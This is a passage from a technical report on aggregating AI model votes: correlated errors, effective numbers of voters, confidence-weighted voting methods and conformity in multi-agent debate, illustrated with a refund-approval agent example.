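*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that the effective number of voters describes how precisely the votes estimate an average, and that the winner of a vote has a different limit. Two invented panels show how large the difference can be. Each has five voters who are right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, so both have 1.7 effective voters.

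On one panel, the voters all copy a single voter on half of the requests and vote independently on the rest. The majority is right 76.8% of the time. On the other panel, every voter is right on the 54% of requests that are easy, but each has only a 35% chance of being right on the other 46%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is worse than one voter. Adding voters raises the first panel's accuracy towards 85% and lowers the second's towards 54%. The effective number measures how much the voters repeat one another, but an operator can only find out whether voting helps by testing the vote itself.

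### How much error remains with unlimited voters

For votes to approve or reject, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the error that remains when the number of voters is infinite:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In this model, each voter has a hidden score that combines a part shared by all voters with a part of its own, and it votes wrongly when the score crosses a threshold. ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between votes. For voters that are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between votes.

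Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking math solutions, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. The hidden correlation between the errors of open models from different families averaged about 0.6. At that level, an infinite panel of voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples hardly reduced the loss from errors.

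The limit applies to any rule for combining the votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same expression as a lower bound on the error of the best possible rule.

### Why resampling settles on one answer

As one model is sampled repeatedly on the same input, each answer's share of the samples approaches the probability the model gives it. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier refund example, 55% of the agent's reasoning chains favored the full $84 and 45% favored the correct $48. Adding samples makes the agent look surer of the wrong amount and lowers the chance that the majority is right, from 45% with one sample to 41% with five and about 16% with 101.

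Bay and Yearick tested voting on records of a small Llama model that had attempted each of 500 math problems 256 times. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. The vote was right on only 45%, compared with about 27% for a single sample, and barely improved after 64 samples. Voting helped because the wrong answers were scattered, so the right answer could win without a majority. More than half of the attempts were right on only 20% of the problems.

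Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose because a few large gains outweighed the many losses. Agreement between samples was a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

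The benefit of adding voters depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30 copies. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, and going from one copy to 30 changed their accuracy by no more than a percentage point. Two models that always reason first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. More samples raise accuracy only when the most frequent answer is right, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says they always raise it.

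Reasoning also has a cost, as Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. For each problem, Althoubi computed the chance that two wrong answers match:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. If four wrong samples give $84 and one gives $132, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, usually by about 0.13, which made wrong answers harder to outvote. Reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

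### How often different models make the same mistake

Changing models helps only if the models fail on different inputs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: HuggingFace's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. In the third, 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of resumes and job descriptions for fit.

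On the leaderboards, the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice would give 33%. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

They then looked for features that predicted agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their mistakes 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. An operator who picks the most accurate model from each of several companies may therefore get a panel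 whose members share their remaining mistakes.

One possible reason is that a strong model's few errors fall on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key. Wrong answer keys would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for numerical estimates and found that removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

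Models with different names may still be the same model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Later studies expressed such overlaps as a number of effective voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. With independent voters of the same accuracy, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Weighting the votes by accuracy improved the panel by only 0.2 points.

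*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) extended the same kind of test to 32 models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt checked labels for an online shop.

| Panel | Mean correlation of errors | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 32 models | – | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
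| Fortuna and Bertalanič, a team of 5 models chosen for accuracy | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |

These panels differ in size and task, but each is equivalent to between one and three independent voters. Five judges already provide 90% of what nine do, by Kohli's figures. A panel equivalent to so few independent voters can still be useful, since the one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members.

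### When one family outvotes the best model

A large family of similar models can control a vote. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Across the three test sets, errors had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.73 within a family and 0.46 to 0.58 between families. By a related measure, the 17 models were worth 2.5 to 3.6 voters.

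On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, depending on the test set, the best model was right and the majority was wrong. Bugaud reports that voting scored 0% on these questions, but this is mostly because they were selected as ones the majority got wrong. On VQAv2, the largest set, voting lost about 2.0 points on such questions and gained about 2.2 on questions that the best model got wrong, so the 17 models together were hardly better than the best one alone. On another set, GQA, the panel scored slightly lower than its best member even with log-odds weights, at 64.0% against 64.3%.

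Bugaud held a vote within each family and then another between families. This recovered 18% to 26% of the questions on which the best model had lost the vote, but it gave weak families the same weight as strong ones and lowered overall accuracy on two of the three sets. A milder correction raised accuracy on all three, though only by 0.17 to 0.31 points. It divides each model's weight by the size of its family raised to the power 0.4, then multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. Five models from one family therefore count as about 2.6 models before the adjustment for accuracy.

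Other studies found a weaker family effect. Kohli's pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear effect after allowing for the models' ability. Much of the difference between studies may come from how they define a family. Bugaud's largest family included three fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, which are close to copies, while Kohli's same-company pairs were separately released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An operator should avoid close copies, but can't assume that models from different companies are independent.

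### Choosing voters and measuring their overlap

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would be the most accurate models available. For correlated errors, they build the panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose vote gives the most information about the right answer, given the votes already on the panel. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, panels chosen this way did better than panels chosen by accuracy alone.

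To measure the overlap, an operator can reuse the labelled decisions that served for calibration. Kohli's estimates settled down at about 200 items. Each voter judges every decision without seeing the other votes, and the operator records a 1 for each error and a 0 for each right answer. For two voters with error rates e_1 and e_2 who are both wrong on a share e_12 of decisions, the correlation is:

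φ = (e_12 − e_1e_2) / √(e_1(1 − e_1) e_2(1 − e_2))

Suppose two voters each misjudge 40 of 200 refunds, with 20 refunds misjudged by both. The correlation between their errors, φ, is then (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.375. If every pair among three voters has this correlation, the panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. The operator can estimate the uncertainty in this figure by drawing 200 decisions with replacement from the original 200, recomputing the figure, and repeating this a few thousand times.

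The estimate of φ is unstable when errors are rare. If each voter is wrong on only ten of the 200 refunds, one more shared error raises φ by about 0.1, so the operator needs more labels. Rechecking the label wherever every voter disagrees with it also helps, because a wrong label looks like a shared mistake.

For votes to approve or reject, the operator should measure how alike the voters are on right and wrong refunds separately, since the two can differ. Shared approvals of wrong refunds cost the most. If two voters each approve 20% of wrong refunds, both approve 4% of them when the voters are independent, but about 10% at the hidden correlation of 0.6 that Li and Hai measured. If voters are more alike on wrong refunds than on right ones, a unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems.

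The number of approvals to require is a separate choice from the panel's membership. Li and Hai compared simple majority with thresholds based on the loss from each kind of error. These thresholds reduced the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale, and allowing for correlation reduced it further to 50.8. An operator can therefore get most of the benefit without modeling correlations, by requiring more approvals when a wrong refund is expensive.

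The final test is to run the vote with and without each voter, on decisions that weren't used to choose the panel. When Kohli did this with a panel of nine judges, removing any one of six of them made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges.

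## Weighting each vote by its confidence

A confidence-weighted vote weights each ballot by how confident the voter is in that answer. A plain vote counts a guess as much as a near-certainty. Weighting voters by their past accuracy doesn't change this, because each voter keeps the same weight on every decision. Confidence weighting can help even when all the ballots come from one model.

### How the weighting rule decides the vote

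Suppose three agents judge a proposed refund. One approves it with a confidence of 0.99, and two deny it with a confidence of 0.70 each.

The simplest rule adds the raw scores for each decision, so the denials win by 1.40 to 0.99. Under this rule, one vote can never beat two opposing votes that both score above 0.5, because no score exceeds 1.

A softmax over the votes can exaggerate the differences between scores:

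w_i = exp(c_i / T) / Σ_j exp(c_j / T)

Here c_i is the confidence of vote i and T is a temperature that the operator chooses. A very high T makes all the weights nearly equal, so the result is the same as in a plain majority vote. As T approaches zero, the most confident vote alone determines the result. In this example, the approval wins at any temperature below about 0.42.

A log-odds rule treats each score as a probability:

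w_i = ln(c_i / (1 − c_i))

The approval has a weight of 4.60 and the two denials have a combined weight of 1.69, so the approval wins. The formula is the same as for weights based on a voter's accuracy, but it uses the confidence of the individual vote instead of the voter's accuracy.

The last option is to discard the least confident votes and count the rest. If the system keeps only the most confident vote, it approves the refund.

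These results change if the approving agent is overconfident. Suppose only 80% of its decisions with a score of 0.99 are right. The last column shows the result after the operator corrects that score to 0.80.

| Rule | Weight for approval | Weight for denial | Result | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 1 | 2 | Deny | Deny |
| Raw scores | 0.99 | 1.40 | Deny | Deny |
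| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Deny | Deny |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Approve | Approve |
| Log-odds | 4.60 | 1.69 | Approve | Deny |
| Most confident vote only | 0.99 | – | Approve | Approve |

Only the log-odds result changes, and the denials now win by 1.69 to 1.39. Log-odds weights are the most sensitive to errors near the top of the scale. A vote with a score of 0.9999 outweighs ten opposing votes at 0.70, and a score of exactly 1 has infinite weight. An operator who uses this rule should correct the scores first and cap them at a level the labelled decisions can support.

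The log-odds rule also assumes that the votes are independent. If the two denials come from copies of one model that always agree, together they should count for only about as much as one denial, 0.85. The approval would then win even after the correction, by 1.39 to 0.85.

Base rates cause a further problem. If 76% of proposed refunds are right, a calibrated score already reflects this, and adding three scores counts it three times. For n voters and a base rate b, the corrected total is:

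Σ (log-odds for approval) − (n − 1) × ln(b / (1 − b))

With the original scores, the first term is 4.60 − 1.69 = 2.90, which corresponds to a 95% chance that the refund is right. Subtracting 2 × 1.15 leaves 0.60, or a 64% chance. The approval still wins, but 64% is far below the 97.5% that the operator needs before paying $200 without a review. A denial with a confidence of 0.70 counts for more than it seems to, because the agent reached it despite a base rate that favours approval.

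### Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the softmax rule on repeated samples from one model. Their method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), has four steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. The software gives each response a confidence score.
3. A softmax turns the scores for that question into weights.
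4. The software adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

The exponential and the temperature in the softmax affect which answer wins, but dividing by the sum doesn't, because it scales all the weights equally.

Weighting votes could reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If right answers had twice the weight of wrong ones, fewer than 10 samples would be enough.

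The researchers tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four datasets: GSM8K (school math), MATH (harder math), MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) and Big-Bench-Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). They used a tenth of the data to choose a temperature for each model and type of score. For each question they drw 30 responses, then repeatedly picked smaller sets from these to simulate votes of different sizes.

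The table shows how many samples a plain vote needed to match the accuracy of a weighted vote with five or ten samples, averaged over all models and datasets.

| Confidence score | To match 5 weighted samples | To match 10 weighted samples | Samples saved at 10 | Relative gain in accuracy at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 8.4 | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% |
| Length-normalised probability | 6.5 | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% |
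| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% |

A plain vote needed almost nineteen samples to match the accuracy of ten samples weighted by P(True). The saving may be larger, because the researchers counted 31 samples whenever a plain vote of 30 was still less accurate. But the gain in accuracy is small. A relative gain of 1.1% would raise an accuracy of 70% to only 70.8%. A plain vote needs many more samples to make up even that difference, because each extra sample adds so little by this stage. The method is therefore mainly a way to save compute.

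Replacing the softmax weights with raw P(True) scores reduced the saving from 46% to 32%. P(True) gives very similar scores to different responses, so the softmax needs a low temperature to separate them, and a badly chosen temperature removes the benefit. An operator would have to tune the temperature on labelled decisions.

### Why the best-calibrated score was the worst weight

The score with the lowest calibration error saved the fewest samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical model that answers 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones correctly. Its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones, so its scores are perfectly calibrated. But they are useless for weighting votes, because all answers to the same question get the same weight.

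A vote needs a score that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. The paired comparison described earlier, in which P(True) did best, measures this. The researchers call it within-question discrimination (WQD):

WQD = (1/N) × Σ_q Σ_r Σ_w [c(r) > c(w)]

Here r is a right response to question q, w is a wrong one, and N is the total number of pairs. The bracket is 1 if r has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise. A question whose 30 responses split evenly between right and wrong contributes 225 pairs, while one with a single wrong response contributes 29, so the metric gives the most weight to questions where the vote is close.

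| Confidence score | ECE after temperature scaling | WQD | Samples saved at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |

WQD ranks the four scores in the same order as the savings, unlike calibration error. Four scores are few, but the reason for this result is general. Ordinary AUROC has the same weakness as calibration error here, because it mostly compares answers to different questions. A score that gates refunds well may therefore be a poor weight for choosing between two refund amounts.

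Two doctoral students read 90 responses, without knowing the confidence scores or the correct answers, to see what the scores reflected. They found signs of poor reasoning, such as missing calculations, in 67% of the responses with low confidence relative to others for the same question, and in 33% of those with high confidence. Half of the low-confidence responses in the sample were correct, so the difference isn't only due to wrong answers showing more signs of poor reasoning.

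### Filtering long chains of reasoning

CISC scores a response after the model has finished it. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, and averaging confidence over all of them can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DeepConf, a method that scores parts of a chain of reasoning (a trace) and drops the weakest traces.

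Their basic measure is the confidence at token position i:

C_i = −(1/k) × Σ_j ln P_i(j)

The sum covers the k most probable tokens at that position. A more confident model gets a higher score because when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, so their negated logarithms are large. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.1, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.1. The score is not a probability and has no upper limit, so it can't go into a log-odds formula.

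DeepConf combines the token scores in several ways:

- **Group confidence** is the average over a sliding window, usually of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.
- **Bottom-10% confidence** is the average of the lowest tenth of a trace's windows, and **lowest group confidence** is the single lowest window.
- **Tail confidence** is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model settles on its answer.

The system can use any of these as weights in a vote. It can also keep only the top 10% or 90% of traces before voting. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces for each problem and drew 64 samples of 512 traces from them. The problems came from four math competitions and, for two of the three models, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average accuracy over each model's test sets, calculated from Fu and colleagues' results.

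| Method | DeepSeek-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 72.2% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Plain majority of 512 | 80.9% | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| Weighted by average confidence | 80.9% | 78.9% | 93.4% |
| Weighted by tail confidence, top 90% kept | 80.8% | 79.3% | 94.3% |
| Weighted by tail confidence, top 10% kept | 86.4% | 79.2% | 93.9% |

Voting itself brought most of the improvement. Weighting by average confidence changed the results by at most 0.4 percentage points on any test set, as one would expect when raw weights differ little between traces. Filtering to the top 10% helped one model a great deal and the other two very little on average.

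Some individual scores changed a lot, in both directions, which the averages don't show. With the 10% filter, DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT, a student math competition, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to models being confident in wrong answers, and suggest the 90% filter as the safer choice. Their most quoted result is 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, compared with 97.0% for a plain majority vote. HMMT and AIME each have only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and resampling the traces can't make up for the small number of problems.

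### Stopping early

DeepConf can also apply the filter while the model is still generating traces. For each problem, it first generates 16 complete traces and finds the lowest group confidence in each. To keep roughly the top 10%, it sets a threshold at the 90th percentile of these values. It then stops any new trace as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the threshold. It stops sampling altogether when one answer has 95% of the total weight, or when the number of traces reaches 512.

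On the four math competitions, this version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain majority of 512 complete traces, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points. The milder 90% filter reduced token use by 19% to 59%, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +1.6 points.

Using confidence doesn't account for all of these savings. Plain majority voting could also stop early, once 95% of the votes agreed, but the baseline always used all 512 traces.

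A refund agent would probably gain little from the more detailed measures. If it reasons for 300 tokens before a call, tail confidence equals the average over the whole chain. DeepConf also requires the probabilities of several alternatives at every reasoning token. Commercial providers rarely return these, so the operator would need to host an open model.

### Smaller gains with 128 traces

A later test with fewer traces showed much less benefit. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) used the same token scores but fed them as a sequence to a small trained neural network, NeuralConf. The network estimates the chance that a trace is right using only the trace's last 2,048 confidence values, not the question or the text. That estimate becomes the weight of the trace's vote.

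They trained it on 600 questions from each of three datasets and tested it on another 300, with 128 traces per question from a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Voting rule | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU science and math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail confidence, top 90% kept | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail confidence, top 10% kept | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Bottom-10% confidence, top 10% kept | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
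| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf's lead over a plain majority is 0.3 to 0.7 points, or about one or two questions out of 300. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and got similar results, but this doesn't show that the lead would hold on other questions.

Filtering to the top 10% lowered accuracy on all three datasets, by as much as eight points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how few votes were left, since 10% of 128 traces is about 13, compared with about 51 in the DeepConf tests. They didn't compare the filtered traces with 13 chosen at random, so it is also possible that this small model's most confident traces were no better than the rest.

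NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones clearly better than tail confidence did, yet the votes barely changed. One reason is that better weights can only change the result when the vote is fairly close. Another may be that the researchers measured the separation across questions, so part of the improvement could come from recognising easy questions, which doesn't help a vote.

Confidence in windows near the end of a trace predicted correctness better than confidence in earlier ones. Keramati and colleagues found the opposite in written arguments, where the first few tokens were usually the most informative. Either finding may not hold for other kinds of text.

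### Training confidence to serve as a weight

If a model's confidence works poorly as a vote weight, a developer can try to improve it through training. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLCM, which uses a small network called a probe to read confidence from the model's internal state rather than from token probabilities.

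During training, the software cuts each chain of reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point. This shows how often the reasoning so far leads to the right answer. The software then sorts the points into those where at least half the answers are right and those where fewer are. The reward is:

reward = ±1 for the final answer + λ × (average confidence at good points − average confidence at bad points)

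Suppose the probe gives 0.8 and 0.9 at two good points and 0.3 and 0.5 at two bad ones. The difference between the averages is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. With λ at 0.1, the value in the main experiments, the reward for a correct final answer is 1 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 1.045. The extra term is small and depends only on confidence being higher at better points, so confidence doesn't have to match any particular frequency.

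The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in this way and compared its results with those of two methods described earlier: GRPO, which rewards only right answers, and RLCR, which also penalises miscalibrated stated confidence. The accuracies are averages across their benchmarks, with reasoning limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Training | One answer | Plain majority | Confidence-weighted vote | Source of the weight |
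|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% | Probe |
| RLCM | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% | Probe |
| RLCR | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% | Stated confidence |

Weighting votes by confidence added 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for GRPO, but lowered RLCR's result by 0.8. GRPO and RLCM both used a probe to measure confidence, while RLCR states its own, so comparing GRPO with RLCM is a fairer test of the training than comparing either with RLCR. Wang and colleagues note that RLCR's stated confidence scores fall in a narrow range, which gives its votes similar weights.

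Training can therefore make confidence a better weight, but the gain is small compared with the roughly ten points that voting adds by itself. RLCM also rewards differences between points in the same chain, but a vote compares separate chains, so training directly for differences between chains might work better. Either approach requires the operator to retrain the model and read its internal state, which rules out rented models.

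### When the voters are different models

Different models usually don't score their confidence on the same scale, as samples from one model do. If one model scores nearly all its refund decisions between 0.95 and 0.99 and another stays between 0.60 and 0.80, the first will outweigh the second even if it is less accurate. The softmax doesn't solve this, because it treats the scores as comparable. Token probabilities are also harder to compare because models divide text into tokens differently, so the same refund amount may be one token for one model and three for another. Fitting a correction for each model on labelled decisions puts the scores on a common scale. Systems that pick the model with the highest log-likelihood need this correction too.

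An early team method used a fixed correction instead. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 answer a question, discuss it for up to three rounds and then vote. Each model stated its confidence as a number. Because the models nearly always stated high numbers, the researchers converted them to weights with wider gaps:

| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
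| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

In the refund vote, this table would give the approval a weight of 0.8 and the two denials a combined 0.6, so the refund would go through. If the approving agent had stated 0.80, its vote would be worth 0.5 and the denials would win. Log-odds weights give the same results in both cases. However, the table applies one conversion to every model, so it reduces overconfidence in general but doesn't correct for some models being more overconfident than others.

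On 100 questions from StrategyQA, which need several steps of everyday reasoning, a plain majority vote was right 76% of the time. Weighting the votes by the unconverted confidence numbers raised this to 78%, and using the converted weights raised it to 79%. On 100 school math problems, the figures were 83%, 84% and 85%. Each difference is only one or two questions, and Chen and colleagues chose these converted weights after comparing them with four other sets, so their small lead may be partly luck. In a separate comparison on StrategyQA, the most confident model's answer was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority.

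The choice of models affected accuracy more than the use of confidence did. Replacing the three models with three copies of ChatGPT lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 79.0% to 72.2%, while removing confidence from both the discussion and the vote lowered it only to 77.7%. By the end of the third round the models agreed on every question, so weighting their votes could not change the result at that point. These models are long out of date, but later confidence-weighted teams build on the same idea.

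### Weights from a track record

Votes can also be weighted by each voter's record instead of its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer questions in nine areas of science. A committee of grader models scored each answer from −100 to 100 and attached a margin of uncertainty. The software averaged these grades into a table with one entry for each model and type of task. In one area, for example, GPT-4o averaged 85.9, Llama 3.3 72.1 and Gemini 2.0 67.3.

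The system gives all the answers and the table to another model, the aggregator, which writes a combined answer. The system doesn't multiply votes by these numbers, so the aggregator determines how much each record counts. An operator can't check that weighting with arithmetic, although they could in the refund vote.

The researchers compared this method with other ways of combining the same models, both on the science questions and on writing research proposals. Gains are relative to the individual models' average score.

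| Method | Gain on science questions | Gain on proposals | Tokens per science task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 5.0% | 2.4% | 4,830 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3.7% | 2.8% | 4,830 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 11.0% | 5,360 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 9.3% | 15,310 |

The confidence-weighted vote did worse than a plain majority on the science questions and only slightly better on the proposals. Yao and colleagues based it on CISC, which Taubenfeld and colleagues had tested on samples from one model. With nine models, the confidence scores can be on different scales, but Yao and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the poor result.

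The gain from Roundtable Policy doesn't show that the track record is a better weight, because its aggregator writes a new answer and can combine parts of several, which a vote can't do. Mixture-of-Agents also combines answers but keeps no track record, and it did about as well on the science questions at almost three times the cost. Better evidence for the track record is that results improved as the researchers added rounds of grading, and that with only one round the team of models did worse than the average single model.

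Language models did all the grading, both for the record and for the final results. When four other grader models rescored the outputs, Roundtable Policy still came first or second each time. But on biology it scored below eight of the nine models it combined, which the researchers attributed to errors the models shared.

A track record also gives a model the same weight on a clear refund request and a confusing one of the same type, whereas the model's confidence can differ between them. Track records and confidence could be combined, with the record setting the correction for each voter and the token probabilities measuring the voter's confidence in the current case.

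| Method | Voters | Where the weight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| CISC with P(True) or length-normalised probability | Samples of one model | Token probabilities |
| CISC with stated confidence | Samples of one model | Stated confidence |
| DeepConf | Samples of one model | Token probabilities, including the alternatives |
| NeuralConf | Samples of one model | A network trained on token probabilities and past outcomes |
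| RLCM | Samples of one model | A probe of the model's internal state |
| ReConcile | Different models | Stated confidence, converted by a fixed table |
| Roundtable Policy | Different models | Past performance, as graded by other models |

None of these studies tested tool calls, and only the single-model methods used token probabilities, so an operator who wants to weight a team's votes on refunds by token probability has to test the idea first. The test should compare the weighted vote with a plain majority on split votes, since weights can't change unanimous ones. If three agents disagree on 15% of refunds, 200 labelled refunds include only about 30 split votes. If the weighted vote decides 24 of those correctly and the plain majority decides 21, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the operator should label more split votes before adopting the more complicated rule.

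## Voters that influence one another or fail

In most of the votes described so far, no voter saw another's answer. If the refund agents read one another's proposals before voting, an agent that proposed $84 may notice that only one item broke and switch to $48. An agent that correctly proposed $48 may also switch to $84 because two others sound sure of it. The final vote looks more united in both cases, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement between voters that answered separately.

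### The usual debate protocol

*Debate or Vote* (2025) sets out how agents typically debate:

1. Each agent answers alone.
2. Each agent reads the latest answers of the agents it is connected to, then answers again.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Software combines the final answers, typically by majority vote.

With no rounds of discussion, this is a plain majority vote, so comparing the two shows what the communication adds.

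### Persuasion and conformity

An agent may change its answer during a debate without being influenced by the others. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. On the 1,040 disputed questions they analyzed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: with only its own earlier answer, with the other copies' answers as well, or with both their answers and their reasoning as well.

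Even when the agent saw nothing from the other copies, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer once the agent saw what the others had chosen. The researchers call this strict conformity, because the agent had no new reasons to consider. These switches corrected 349 answers, made 295 correct answers wrong and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases.

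Changes prompted by argument were no more reliable. Another 487 answers stayed the same under the first two conditions and changed only when the agent could read the others' reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected a wrong answer and 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The number of peers that agreed with an agent strongly affected whether it switched its answer. The table covers agents that had kept their answer in the control and then read the others' reasoning. The last column includes only agents with at least one correct peer.

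| Peers (of four) who shared the agent's answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 14.8% |

An agent that was the only one with the right answer almost always gave it up. When both groups had the same level of support, corrections were still about 8 percentage points more likely than new errors. But about half of the wrong agents that had kept their answer in the control had no correct peer to learn from.

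The second round made individual agents more accurate without making the debate a better way to decide.

| What agents saw in the second round | Accuracy of individual agents, disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Their own answer | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| The others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
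| The others' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

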